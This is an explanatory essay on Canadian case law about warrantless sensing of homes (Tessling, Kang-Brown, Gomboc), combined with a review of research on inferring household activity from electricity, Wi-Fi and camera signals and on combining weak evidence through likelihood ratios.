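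Abella admitted that the FLIR was less informative than a wiretap. She was more concerned that the state could use heat to draw conclusions about private life, since many activities that warm a wall, such as taking a bath or using lights at unusual hours, are "intensely personal". She called the intrusion subtle but "almost Orwellian in its theoretical capacity". Although she found that the police had acted in good faith, she excluded the evidence, reasoning that the intrusion into a home was serious and that marijuana was among the less harmful drugs. Tessling was also acquitted of the weapons charges, because the Crown had not argued that the guns should be treated separately.

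### Binnie's factors, in order

On October 29, 2004, the Supreme Court of Canada voted 7–0 to restore the conviction. Justice Ian Binnie wrote the judgment, and McLachlin, now Chief Justice, joined it without writing separately this time. Binnie divided privacy into privacy of the body, of places and of information, and treated Tessling's claim as mainly about information. Abella had treated the flight as equivalent to a search of the home, but Binnie called it an external search for information about the home that might or might not support an inference about what was happening inside.

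He then adapted a list of questions from *R. v. Edwards* (1996), a case about drugs in the apartment of the accused's girlfriend. One question concerned the subject matter of the image, and both sides accepted the description in the RCMP's warrant application. According to that description, the camera senses only heat from outside surfaces, but an operator can compare those surfaces to detect patterns showing rooms that "may be housing" a growing operation. Binnie concluded that a FLIR image is only as helpful as the inferences it can support. These were "extremely limited", because the camera could not tell one source of heat from another.

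Tessling had a direct interest in the subject matter because the house was his home, unlike Edwards, who had lost on this point because the apartment was not his.

Tessling had not testified about whether he expected privacy, so Binnie presumed that he regarded what happened in his home as private. The Crown compared escaping heat to smoke from a chimney and argued that Tessling had exposed it voluntarily. Binnie rejected this argument, which is similar to the American "waste heat" theory, because few people think of hiding their home's heat loss and they would struggle to do it. He doubted that anyone living "in a land of melting snow and spotty home insulation" had a serious privacy interest in the heat pattern itself. But the police wanted the pattern for what it might reveal about activities inside the home, and Tessling did expect those activities to be private.

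Binnie warned courts not to make too much of this question. People who fear that someone is tapping their phones may stop expecting privacy, but they should not lose their constitutional protection as a result. The expectation of privacy is "a normative rather than a descriptive standard", so protection depends on what people are entitled to expect.

Was the expectation objectively reasonable? Binnie considered seven points:

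1. **The place.** The police had photographed a home. Binnie called this important but "not controlling".
2. **Public view.** Anyone can see snow melting unevenly on a badly insulated roof. The camera could not see through a wall, or even a window, so in Binnie's view it recorded only what was already exposed to the public. He conceded that the public could not see the heat pattern in the same detail.
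3. **Abandonment.** Tessling had not voluntarily given up the heat.
4. **Third parties.** Nobody else had the information in a form visible to the naked eye that would have helped the police.
5. **Intrusiveness.** The image revealed only that something in the house was producing heat, and Binnie remarked that it "would be strange if it were otherwise". He called the camera "non-intrusive in its operations" and its data "mundane".
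6. **The technology itself.** FLIR cameras were not in general public use, but Binnie thought this mattered less than the information they gave the police.
7. **Intimate details.** The image revealed nothing from Tessling's biographical core.

Several of these answers favoured Tessling, including those on the place, abandonment and third parties. He lost because Binnie gave more weight to how little the image showed. Binnie also relied mainly on this point in his answers on intrusiveness, the technology and intimate details, so it largely decided the case even though the test lists many circumstances.

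Binnie also held that the seriousness of the offence, which Sopinka had weighed against Plant's privacy claim, does not affect whether a person can reasonably expect privacy. Otherwise, that expectation would depend on what the police suspected was inside the home. He accepted that seriousness may matter when a judge decides whether a search was reasonable or whether to admit the evidence.

### "Meaningless" images and present capability

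The result depends on two premises about the camera. The first is that a heat image is "meaningless" on its own. Binnie took the word from Abella and called it the key to the case. Abella had used it to argue the opposite, writing that the emanations mean nothing alone but that it would be wrong to ignore why police photograph them. Binnie meant that an image could not by itself justify a warrant, because it did not identify the activity producing the heat. He quoted the Crown's lawyer, who compared getting a warrant to piling straws on one side of a fulcrum and called the FLIR image one of the straws.

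An image can be too weak to justify a warrant alone and still be strong evidence. One measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable a signal is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a heat pattern is five times as likely in a house with a growing operation as in one without. If one house in a thousand has such an operation, a house with the pattern has only about a 0.5 percent chance of having one. But if tips have already raised the probability to 25 percent, the same pattern raises it to about 63 percent. A court could reasonably call the image useless in the first situation. In the second, the police could get a warrant only because of the image, as the Crown conceded they did in Tessling's case.

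Binnie's use of the straws shows he understood that evidence accumulates. His judgment is therefore best read as holding that a clue this ambiguous reveals too little to need a judge's approval, however useful it becomes alongside other clues. That position is defensible, but "meaningless" is a poor word for such a clue.

The second premise is that courts should judge a technology by its present capability. Abella had looked to what the FLIR might do in theory. Binnie agreed that technological surveillance of homes raises "extremely serious concerns" but wanted courts to address them "as they truly arise". He wrote that if the cameras improve and the nature and quality of the information change, "it will be a different case". Tessling's lawyer had relied on *R. v. Wong* (1990), in which the Court said that section 8 covers any means of electronic intrusion that technology might give the police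 in future. Binnie replied that *Wong* did not prohibit every warrantless use of technology, and that a court still had to ask whether the device in fact intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy.

The holding depends on these premises. Binnie repeatedly limited his findings to "existing" technology or "this stage of its development", and he based his account of the camera on evidence that both sides had accepted. Tessling therefore leaves a later court free to find that Canadians have privacy in the heat leaving their homes, if evidence shows that police can identify activities from heat images.

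Under Kyllo only the measurement matters, but Binnie asked what conclusions the technique would support, so under his test better software should matter as much as a better lens. He did not have to decide whether "present" capability means capability on the day of the flight or on the day of the analysis. The two could differ if the police analyse an image with newer software than they had when they took it.

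### Where Binnie departed from Kyllo

The Ontario Court of Appeal had discussed Kyllo at length, and Binnie explained why he would not follow it. Scalia's majority had relied on the sanctity of the home, but Binnie wrote, "We do not go so far." He acknowledged that the FLIR generates information about the home, but wrote that section 8 "protects people, not places". He therefore rejected Scalia's view that every detail of a home is intimate. Information that a house had unidentified heat sources, or that its heat was uneven, was not enough to engage the Charter.

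Binnie linked Scalia's view to originalism, the theory that judges should read a constitution according to its original meaning. He saw no use in comparing the technology of 2004 with that of 1867, when Canada became a federation, or 1982, when the Charter came into force.

Binnie also found "general public use" too vague to be a test. Abella had similarly contrasted technology with aids "in common use", such as binoculars. Binnie allowed that people might have no reasonable expectation of privacy against such devices, but he asked how a court would decide which ones qualified. He preferred to ask what the police could learn. He openly agreed with Stevens that officials should not have to ignore emissions in the public domain that might reveal a hazard.

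This choice has a drawback, which Binnie accepted. Tessling had pointed out that if a FLIR flight is not a search, the police may take heat pictures of any home whenever they like without a judge's approval. "This is true," Binnie wrote. Kyllo protects householders from such warrantless flights even when the picture would show almost nothing.

Protection also changes differently under the two tests as technology develops. Tessling has no equivalent of Kyllo's public-use proviso, so the spread of a device does not by itself remove protection, and people gain protection as the device becomes more revealing. In 2004 a Canadian householder had less protection from thermal imaging than an American one. A cheap and very revealing sensor could reverse that if a Canadian court learned how revealing it was.

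### Early criticism and the case for the judgment

Ian Kerr and Jena McGill used Tessling to examine "information emanation", their term for information carried by emissions such as heat from a house or the smell from a knapsack. Open Rights Group's *Emanations, Snoop Dogs and Reasonable Expectation of Privacy* summarises their article as a study of how courts treat such information in the war on drugs. MacKinnon, in *Tessling, Brown, and A.M.* (2007), cited Kerr and McGill in arguing that courts cannot assess instruments such as the FLIR in isolation.

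MacKinnon thought the Court was right to rule against Tessling. He argued that thousands of activities could have warmed the house, and that no one could have credibly inferred from the FLIR image alone that someone was taking a bath at an odd hour. He also welcomed the Court's refusal to let protection depend on whether a device is in general public use. But he thought the Court's reasoning was too closely tied to one camera and one house.

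MacKinnon's main complaint was that Binnie had not dealt with aggregation, the combining of many individually uninformative records into a revealing picture of a person. The police might use a FLIR camera, a satellite and a sniffer dog on the same house. A court that examines each technique separately may find all three harmless and overlook what the police learned from them together. MacKinnon compared this to data mining, in which the state pieces together a person's life from purchases, loans and other transactions. He proposed that courts look at the cumulative effect.

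His proposal addresses a real gap. In Tessling, a judge reviewed the combined evidence before the police entered the house, but nobody had to approve the gathering of the heat image. But officers would find a cumulative test hard to apply. A flight might be lawful when they make it and become part of a search only when they add another sensor, so they would need to know when to stop and ask for a warrant.

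MacKinnon also wanted the Court to say how strong an inference must be before section 8 applies. He asked what would happen if a device gave a 16 or 40 percent chance that something private was in a particular place. He did not think the police should be free to use a device just because its results were uncertain, and he favoured a low threshold. Binnie's phrase "nature and quality" does not settle the question, since a device can reveal an unimportant fact with great accuracy or an intimate one with very little.

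Lower courts soon ran into this problem. In a 2005 Alberta case, a sniffer dog at a bus station smelled drugs in the bag of a traveller named Kang-Brown. The dog was right 90 to 92 percent of the time, so its reaction was far more informative than a heat image. The trial judge relied on Tessling and still found no search. She thought section 8 protected things like political views and religious beliefs, and the dog had revealed nothing of that kind. The Ontario Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in a case where a dog sniffed students' backpacks at a school.

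MacKinnon objected more broadly to deciding these cases one at a time. In *Hunter*, the Court had wanted to prevent unjustified searches before they happen. If the rules are unclear, officers can more easily show that they acted in good faith, and judges may then admit evidence from an unlawful search. This danger is real but limited, since Abella accepted the officers' good faith and excluded the evidence anyway. MacKinnon also criticised Binnie for contrasting William Pitt's speech about the poor man's cottage with Tessling's attempt to shelter a marijuana operation in his basement. The Court had held in *Wong* that judges should ask what privacy people in general can expect, without considering the crime. Binnie's remark did not affect his analysis, but it invited lower courts to consider what the police eventually found.

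The best defence of the judgment is that Binnie decided the case on evidence of what the police could learn, and left room for a different answer when that evidence changed. He thought a judicial "catalogue" of permitted techniques was "scarcely feasible", because the police had or were developing so many. A rule written for imagined devices might restrict a crude camera because of capabilities it would never have. His approach also partly answers Scalia's worry that an officer cannot know in advance whether a scan will reveal something intimate, since the officer can know what kind of information the camera generally provides. A householder with a sauna was still protected against entry, because the police could not get a warrant on the image alone.

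This defence works well for a single overflight with the camera of 1999. It is weaker for controlling later cameras, because somebody has to prove to a court that the technology has changed, and police forces and manufacturers are likely to know of the change first. A suspect may learn of a flight, as Tessling did, when the police use the image to get a warrant, but neighbours whose houses look cool will probably never learn that anyone photographed them. MacKinnon suggested that Parliament consider Steve Coughlan and Marc Gorbet's proposal to require a warrant, available on reasonable suspicion, for FLIR flights. Without such a law, he warned, the police could fly over poor neighbourhoods looking for someone to suspect.

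## What models learned to read from passive signals, 1992 to 2026

Many different activities can produce nearly the same pattern in electricity readings or in radio waves that have crossed a room. The same kind of ambiguity led Binnie to call Tessling's heat picture "meaningless". Engineers have dealt with it mainly by collecting examples that pair a signal with the activity that produced it, for instance by putting a separate meter on the kettle or asking a volunteer to walk across the room. A program called a classifier adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the recorded activities, and the engineers then test it on recordings they left out of the training.

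High accuracy means little if the test recordings closely resemble the training ones. Police who want to learn something about a suspect at home usually have no labelled recordings of that person or house. Judging an accuracy figure therefore requires knowing whether the day, the person, the room or the whole building changed between training and testing.

### Splitting one meter reading into appliances

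A household's electricity reading is a sum. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the power that each appliance draws at time t, the meter records

x(t) = y₁(t) + y₂(t) + … + ε(t),

where ε is measurement error. The meter supplies only x, and many combinations of appliances add up to the same total. The American engineer George Hart started work on this problem in the 1980s and described his solution fully in a 1992 paper, which he excerpts on his web page *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring*. He looked at changes in the total. When a refrigerator that draws 250 watts starts up, the total jumps by 250 watts, and it drops by the same amount when the refrigerator stops. Hart also measured reactive power, which motors pass back and forth with the grid without consuming it. His refrigerator adds 200 units of reactive power, while a plain heater of the same wattage adds none, so the two leave different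 marks.

Software groups jumps in power use of similar size and treats each group as one appliance. Timing then helps identify the appliance. An electric stove burner on a low setting switches fully on and off within seconds, whereas an oven's thermostat does so over minutes. Light dimmers and variable-speed tools are hard to detect this way because they produce no clear jump.

Hart had already tried a prototype in three homes when he wrote *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows* (1989). It identified appliances ranging from a hot tub pump to a hair drier and reported 75 to 90 percent of the times they switched on or off. Hart also used the appliance data to infer what residents were doing. A water pump, a water heater, a bathroom light and a hair drier running close together suggest that someone is taking a shower, and in one home he inferred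 that an occupant regularly showered at noon, though he wasn't entirely sure until the residents confirmed it. In another home, he could tell when a heated water bed was made because its heater ran for shorter periods under the blankets.

The software only separated a home's total electricity use into a list of appliances. Hart inferred facts about the residents from that list, using ordinary knowledge of how people live. He had built the monitor so that power companies could study demand, but he warned that police could use it to find a counterfeiter's printing press or check a suspect's alibi. He also noted that it could hang on a utility pole, where the residents would never notice it.

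Newer systems learn the marks from data. In *Ask for Any Appliance*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained one model on seven public collections of household measurements. A user describes an appliance in words and can add recordings of similar appliances from other homes. The model then estimates when that appliance ran and how much power it drew. It takes up 15 megabytes, trains in about half an hour on one graphics processor, and returns an estimate in under six milliseconds.

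Its detection score was 0.556 on a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of reported events that really happened) and recall (the share of real events that the model reported):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.556 would mean that the model found 56 percent of the events and that 44 percent of its reports were false alarms. The best rival, which needed a separate network for each of twelve combinations of appliance and dataset, scored 0.571. Hart's figure of 75 to 90 percent covered only appliances that his monitor had already identified and ignored false alarms, so these lower scores do not show that the field has gone backwards.

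The model did much worse on unfamiliar homes. Wang and colleagues measured this with a second score, which summarises the trade-off between missed events and false alarms across all thresholds. On two homes absent from the training data, the model scored 47.5 percent when it had trained on other homes from the same collection, REFIT. When the researchers removed all of REFIT from the training, the score fell to 28.9 percent. Adding REFIT's whole-house readings to the training, without any information about appliances, raised the score to 34.2 percent. A power company has such unlabelled readings for every customer.

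Some appliances are also much easier to add to the model than others. When trained without microwaves, the model scored 13.2 percent at finding them, and ten recorded examples raised that to 21.4 percent. Ten examples did not improve its score for dishwashers. A microwave runs for about a minute and fits into a short recording, while a typical dishwasher cycle in REFIT lasts more than an hour and each fragment resembles something else.

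Reports of very high accuracy in this field can be misleading. *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning* (2026) points out that most appliances are off most of the time. A kettle that runs for 15 minutes a day is off 99 percent of the time, so a program that always outputs "off" is 99 percent accurate but never detects the kettle running.

How often the meter takes a reading matters as much as the software. Wang and colleagues trained on data with a reading at least once a minute, and often every second. Ireland's smart meters record one number every half hour, and a kettle can start and stop well within that time. *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data* (2026) makes up for some of the missing detail with householders' answers to a few questions about their homes and comparisons of each home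 with similar ones among 2,968 households. An investigator working in secret could make those comparisons but could not question the householders.

Power companies already run such analysis on a large scale. *NILMFormer* (2025) reports that the French company EDF produces weekly estimates for each appliance for about 3.6 million customers who have agreed to it. On the island of La Réunion, EDF used the same method to determine exactly when consenting customers charged their electric cars. In *Daily Household Electricity Consumption in Community-Dwelling Older Individuals With Cognitive Impairment*, medical researchers Nakagawa, Tanabe and colleagues (2025) studied how electricity use relates to cognitive impairment in older people living at home. They examined daily household consumption, which is far coarser than a record of individual appliances.

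### How a body shows up in Wi-Fi

Radio waves from a Wi-Fi router reach a laptop by many paths, some direct and others reflected off walls, furniture and people. A person walking across the room changes some of these paths, and therefore the signal the laptop receives.

Equipment that follows a standard introduced with Wi-Fi 5 routinely measures these changes. The router sends a test signal whose content is preset on every device. The laptop compares the signal it receives with the preset one to calculate how the room altered it. It then compresses the result into a set of angles and sends them back so the router can aim its next transmission better. The laptop sends this message, called beamforming feedback, unencrypted, so anyone in range with an ordinary Wi-Fi card can record it without the network's password.

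Earlier researchers mostly worked with the raw measurements, which only a few types of Wi-Fi card make available. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) surveys two dozen such systems. One of them, WifiU, built in 2016 by Wei Wang, Alex Liu and Muhammad Shahzad, identified 50 people by their walk with 79.3 percent accuracy. Most of the other studies tested fewer than 30 people, and small groups make a classifier look more accurate than it is. Todt and colleagues rebuilt a system with a reported accuracy of 88.9 percent on six people. Their version reached about 69 percent on six of their own volunteers and did significantly worse on larger groups.

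In November 2024, researchers recorded 197 volunteers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany and obtained usable beamforming feedback for 161 of them. Each volunteer walked back and forth 20 times at a normal pace, then again with a backpack, with a crate of bottles, through a turnstile and at a faster speed. Receivers in four positions, one in the next room, picked up the router's signal. Each walk produced about 40 feedback messages of 740 numbers each. The researchers fed these messages, with almost no preprocessing, to a standard neural network for sequences to test what an attacker without special knowledge could do.

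After training on 80 percent of the normal walks, the network identified the right person in 99.5 percent of the rest. Guessing would have succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. The network still identified people reliably when they carried a crate or hurried, though it had trained only on normal walking. To check whether it had merely learned some peculiarity of each recording session, the researchers gave it recordings of the empty room made between volunteers. It could not match them to the people who came before or after.

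This is strong evidence that the feedback contains information about how a person walks, but it falls well short of showing that a stranger can be identified in his own house. The network matched each walk to one of the 161 people it had trained on and had no option to label a walker as unknown. The volunteers were 23 years old on average and had agreed not to wear skirts, heels or baggy clothes. Their training and test walks came from a session of an hour at most, and the researchers list long-term reliability among the open questions.

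Identification was weakest when the receiver's position changed. A network trained on one position identified fewer than 5 percent of walks correctly from the other three. Between two receivers mounted one above the other, accuracy reached only a little over 25 percent. The network had learned how each person disturbs one set of radio paths, and people disturb other paths differently. Moving the laptop to another shelf might therefore spoil the identification, and a different building changes every path.

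Detecting whether anyone is home is simpler and carries over to new buildings much better. *Lend Me Your Beam* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents LeakyBeam, a detector that needs no training in the building it monitors. It detects movement from variations in the strength values in the feedback. If nothing moves, it checks the signal's phase (the wave's position within its cycle) for the slow rhythm of breathing. The team tested it with eight routers and eight volunteer occupants in three environments, placing the receiver in three positions in each. From 20 metres outside, it recognised 82.7 percent of the occupied periods and 96.7 percent of the empty ones.

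The detector can work at this distance because the house's own equipment takes the measurements and sends them in digital feedback messages. A listener outside either receives the numbers intact or loses the message, and at 20 metres about three quarters of the messages still arrived. At 25 metres the detector failed, though Xiao and colleagues had not used an external antenna. Radio waves weaken as they pass through a wall, and a rival method that measured them directly from outside did no better than chance at five metres.

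These experiments complicate the idea of a passive sensor. The listener transmits nothing, so it is passive in the same sense as a thermal camera. But the radio energy comes from the household's router, and the listener picks up measurements that the householder's laptop makes and broadcasts. Unlike heat escaping from a wall, this signal exists only because the household uses Wi-Fi. Other Wi-Fi sensing systems send their own signals through a building, which makes them active, like radar. The Karlsruhe experiment was somewhere in between, because it generated heavy traffic on the team's own network to get about ten messages a second. The team then showed that discarding many of the messages hardly reduced accuracy. Xiao and colleagues found that seven of their eight routers prompted more than four messages a second even when the connected device was idle.

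A householder can do little about this alone. Xiao and colleagues designed a defence in which the router scrambles its test signal so that only the router can unscramble it, but manufacturers would have to build it in. The Karlsruhe team wanted privacy protection written into 802.11bf, a technical standard for using Wi-Fi as a sensor. They described the standard as planned, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers identify people through ordinary Wi-Fi routers with 99.5% accuracy* dates its publication to 2025.

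Some Wi-Fi inferences need no trained model. In *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2026), researchers played the part of a neighbour in a real apartment building who could write simple scripts but had no training in machine learning. They recorded encrypted traffic from the flat next door. Without reading the content, they used the timing and size of the messages and the strength of the radio signal to work out which devices the residents owned, when and where they used them, and the outline of their day.

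### Heat pictures and ordinary video

Cameras give a classifier more information than a meter does, because a picture shows where things are. A person is usually warmer than the room, so a thermal camera indoors shows a bright shape whose position and posture suggest what the person is doing. *Detecting changes in health and daily activities using environmental and electricity sensors* (2026) describes thermal imaging as one of the usual tools for monitoring whether frail people living alone are still washing and eating. A sequence of frames also shows the person's gait, the same trait that the Karlsruhe network picked up from radio waves.

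In 2008 Wim Verkruysse, Lars Svaasand and Stuart Nelson showed that a consumer digital camera could record heart and breathing rates from more than a metre away, in normal room light. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin of the face, so the skin absorbs slightly more light, especially green. The change is too small to see, but a program can recover it by averaging the colour over many pixels and detecting a regular rhythm. The person has to keep fairly still, and the camera needs a clear view of bare skin.

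A thermal camera outside a house can record only the radiation that reaches its lens. The one flown over Tessling's house could not see through walls or windows, so no analysis of its images could recover a face or a pulse from inside. Better software could still learn from the warm outer surfaces, for example from when a wall heats up and how quickly it cools. Measuring that timing would take a series of images, such as those from a camera left running all week, rather than a single picture.

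XModal-ID, a 2019 system included in the survey by Todt and colleagues, combines video and radio. It was designed to decide whether a person behind a wall is the same one who appears in video footage, and it was right 80 percent of the time with six people. That accuracy is modest, but an investigator would need only a video of the suspect walking, whereas the Karlsruhe network requires an earlier radio recording.

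### Whether general-purpose models can read these signals

Everything described so far used software built for one kind of signal. If a general-purpose language model, the kind used in chatbots, could do the same job, an investigator would need neither training data nor an engineer. *Prompting Large Language Models for Training-Free Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pasting meter readings into a prompt and asking which appliances were on.

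With bare instructions, the F1 score was 0.42. The best prompt raised it to 0.59 by adding a worked example, the typical power range of each appliance and the model's own answers for the previous period. Nearly half of the "on" answers were still wrong. Adding the time of day to this prompt made the results worse. The models did worse than specially trained networks in complicated cases, but they worked well on new houses and even in another country when Xue and colleagues changed the appliance descriptions. They also explained their answers in plain language, which might help an officer who has to justify a conclusion, provided the explanation reflects how the model reached it.

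The tested models, from the DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 families, are well over a year old, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models could do in December 2026. They do show that a model can partly interpret meter readings without being specially trained to do so.

So far, language models have relied on added components or training to interpret Wi-Fi signals. *WirelessSenseLLM* (2026) describes a system that produces written accounts of people's movements, including overlapping ones, using a purpose-built adapter that converts radio measurements into a form the language model can use. In *Zero-Fi*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a system to match Wi-Fi signals with written descriptions of activities. Given only a description of a new activity, the system can recognise it without having trained on Wi-Fi recordings of it, which is known as "zero-shot" recognition. Training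 still required many Wi-Fi recordings of other activities.

A language model may not need to read the signal itself, though, because a model that can write and run code can pass the data to a specialised program. The program that Wang and colleagues built is small enough to email. The lack of labelled data from the house in question is a more lasting obstacle, because a better language model does not supply that data.

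### What a weak signal is worth

Most of these detectors make too many mistakes to prove much alone. A hypothetical example shows how much they can prove together. Suppose 1 percent of a city's 10,000 homes have someone on home dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure. A program that looks for dialysis machines in electricity data flags 90 percent of the homes that have one and 5 percent of the homes that don't. Its likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18.

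That sounds decisive, but the program flags 90 of the 100 homes with a machine and 495 of the 9,900 without. Only 90 of the 585 flagged homes, or about 15 percent, have a machine. The general rule is

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio.

The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 18 to 99, which is the same 15 percent.

Suppose a second program uses Wi-Fi to look for someone lying still for hours at the times when dialysis patients usually have treatment. It is as accurate as the first program, and its mistakes are independent of the first program's. A match multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 324 to 99, or about 77 percent. The probability is this high because the first program has already ruled out most of the homes without a dialysis patient.

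Real mistakes often have a common cause. Parents with a new baby may trigger both programs by running the washing machine at night and sitting still for long feeds. Suppose the second program also wrongly flags half of the homes that the first wrongly flagged. Among homes already flagged, the second program's likelihood ratio is then 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8, and the probability rises to only 25 percent.

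| Evidence (invented figures) | Homes with a machine | Homes without one | Chance that such a home has a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Electricity flag | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Both flags, unrelated mistakes | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
| Both flags, half the mistakes shared | 81 | about 248 | 25% |

If the second program repeated the first one's answers, it would add nothing and the figure would stay at 15 percent. But if the Wi-Fi program almost never wrongly flags the homes that the electricity program wrongly flags, two flags together are stronger evidence than the multiplication suggests. An analyst who multiplies likelihood ratios without checking how the errors are related may be wrong in either direction, though overconfidence is more likely because errors in a home often have shared causes.

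Housing providers in the UK increasingly fit environmental sensors to look for problems like mould. *Detecting changes in health and daily activities using environmental and electricity sensors* proposes combining temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and electricity readings to detect changes in a vulnerable tenant's health or habits. A rise in carbon dioxide or humidity alone is hard to interpret, but the pattern across all four readings may distinguish cooking from a bath. However, a weekend visitor can shift all four at once, so four unusual readings are not four separate pieces of evidence that the tenant is ill.

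The likelihood ratio also shows when a detector with lower overall accuracy provides stronger evidence. LeakyBeam detected 82.7 percent of occupied periods and wrongly reported someone at home in 3.3 percent of empty ones, which gives a ratio of about 25. An earlier stage of the same detector looked only for movement. It detected just 57.9 percent of occupied periods, because it missed people who were sitting still, but it raised a false alarm in only 0.3 percent of empty ones. Its ratio is about 190, so its report that someone is home is much stronger evidence, despite its lower overall accuracy. The exact ratio is uncertain because it is based on only about four false alarms.

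Taking more readings with LeakyBeam cannot make its result certain either, because repeated readings from one sensor in one house share most of their causes of error. If the detector checks a house 20 times in one evening, a robot vacuum cleaner may trigger a false alarm each time, and the detector may miss someone asleep at the far end of the house on every check. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a robot vacuum cleaner could cause false alarms. Readings from a different kind of sensor would add far more information than repeated readings from the same one.

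All of these calculations assume that the error rates from the test also hold in the house under investigation. If the false-alarm rate in the dialysis example were 10 percent in a new neighbourhood instead of 5, the likelihood ratio of each program would fall from 18 to 9, and the probability after two independent flags would fall from 77 to 45 percent. Combining signals multiplies the errors in their likelihood ratios, and the drop that Wang and colleagues measured on an unfamiliar collection of homes suggests that such errors could be large.

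## Canadian courts after Tessling, 2008 to 2026

Binnie wrote in Tessling that a heat camera that could reveal more would be "a different case". Four years later he applied the same reasoning to sniffer dogs, a much older technique.

### Why a sniff is a search and a heat image is not

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Kang-Brown* (2008) began at a Calgary bus station, where an RCMP officer was watching for drug couriers. Gurmakh Kang-Brown got off a bus and gave the officer a long stare. The officer approached, told him he was free to leave, and asked to look in his bag. Kang-Brown started to unzip it, then pulled it away when the officer reached for it. A second officer brought over a dog, which sat down to signal that it smelled drugs. The police arrested Kang-Brown before checking the bag.

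The trial judge had found that the dog sniff was not a search, but all nine judges of the Supreme Court held that it was. Binnie, writing for himself and McLachlin, relied on the "significance and quality of the information" that the police obtained about hidden contents. Smell and heat both escape on their own, but the cases differed in what the police could conclude from them. York University's *Sniffing Out the Larger Implications of the Dog Sniff Cases* (2008) notes that Tessling's heat image had several innocent explanations, whereas a trained dog's reaction points to narcotics. Justice Marie Deschamps, who dissented on other grounds, wrote that the sniff allowed a "strong, immediate and direct inference" about what was in the bag.

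Binnie treated the narrowness of a dog sniff as a reason to lower the standard for the search, whereas the U.S. Supreme Court in *Place* had treated it as a reason to find no search. Since a sniff intrudes very little, detects only contraband and is usually right, he would let police use a dog without a warrant if they reasonably suspected a crime. He reasoned that police who already have reasonable grounds to believe a bag contains drugs can get a warrant and do not need the dog. A justice had raised the same problem about thermal imagers at the *Kyllo* argument.

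Deschamps and Justice Marshall Rothstein also accepted reasonable suspicion, and Justice Michel Bastarache would have accepted even less. The other four judges refused to create such a power and would have left the matter to Parliament. By six votes to three, the Court held that the police had breached section 8 and excluded the drugs. Binnie thought the officer was merely speculating when he called for the dog.

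On the same day, the Supreme Court of Canada dismissed the Crown's appeal in *R. v. A.M.* Police had searched an Ontario high school at random with a dog, without suspecting any particular student. The youth court had excluded the evidence and acquitted the student who was charged.

Binnie also required proof of each dog's accuracy, because dogs differ. Even a success rate of 90 percent or more, like that of the dog at the bus station, means less when police have no suspect. Suppose a dog reacts to 91 percent of bags with drugs in them and to 9 percent of bags without. Among 1,000 school bags, ten of which contain drugs, it would pick out about nine correctly and 89 wrongly. The same dog's reaction would be strong evidence against a traveller whom police already had good reason to suspect, but weak evidence against a random student. Yet the sniffs at the bus station and the school were both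 searches. This makes much more sense if the test depends on the kind of fact that a signal points to than if it depends on how sure the police can be afterwards.

### Gomboc: an 18-hour pattern in the electricity

In *R. v. Gomboc (D.J.)* (2010), the Supreme Court of Canada considered electricity use for the first time since *Plant*. Calgary police suspected that Daniel Gomboc was growing marijuana at home. According to the summary in the decision, the house had condensation on its windows, water-stained curtains, unusual ice around the roof vents and no snow on the roof. Without a warrant, police asked the power company, Enmax, to install a digital recording ammeter, a device that records how much electricity flows into a house and when.

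The recorder could not distinguish one appliance from another, but its graph showed a cycle of about 18 hours. This fitted a growing operation, since growers often leave their lamps on that long each day. An officer used the graph and the signs outside the house to get a search warrant, and police found more than 165 kilograms of marijuana. The Alberta Court of Appeal held that the police had also needed a warrant for the recorder, and ordered a new trial. The Supreme Court restored the conviction 7–2, but no more than four judges agreed on the same reasons.

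Deschamps, writing for those four, thought the recorder revealed "nothing but one particular piece of information: the consumption of electricity". She found no evidence in the trial record that anyone could use it to learn about the residents' intimate activities, but limited this finding to the technology of the time. She added that Enmax had its own legitimate interest in measuring its customers' electricity use, especially as it might be the victim of theft. According to York University's *R v Gomboc* (2011), her position was that the data supported no reliable inference about the occupants apart from the growing operation.

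That exception is awkward, because the growing operation was what the police wanted to know about. Deschamps also noted that recorders helped the defence about half the time, by dispelling the suspicion that someone was growing marijuana. She meant this to show that the device was benign, but changing investigators' minds that often also shows that it revealed a great deal about what was happening inside.

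Justice Rosalie Abella, by then on the Supreme Court, wrote for three judges, including Binnie, who had overturned her judgment in Tessling six years earlier. They now agreed that the cyclical pattern permitted a "strong inference" that someone was growing marijuana in the house. Abella wrote that an activity inside a home is presumptively private, even if it is a crime. Binnie could sign this without abandoning Tessling because the recorder could usually identify an activity in the home, which the heat camera could not do.

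Abella's group nevertheless upheld the conviction because an Alberta regulation allowed a power company to give customer information to police unless the customer had asked for confidentiality. Gomboc had not asked for confidentiality or challenged the regulation. Abella wrote that without the regulation, the case "may well have been differently decided".

Chief Justice McLachlin and Justice Morris Fish dissented. privacylawyer.ca's *Supreme Court considers privacy in electricity consumption* (2010) reproduces the official summary of their reasons, which contains the clearest statement about inference in the Canadian cases up to then. They reasoned that the recorder's data was valuable because it allowed "informed predictions concerning the probable activities taking place within a home". A technique that yields such predictions can be intrusive even when they are inconclusive, because they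 still give the police useful private information.

This answers the argument that defeated Tessling, since McLachlin and Fish admitted that the recorder could not identify what was using the electricity, just as the camera could not identify what was producing the heat. They thought it was enough that recorders were "extremely accurate" at disclosing plant-growing operations. But they did not say how accurate a prediction has to be, so MacKinnon's question about the strength of an inference remained open.

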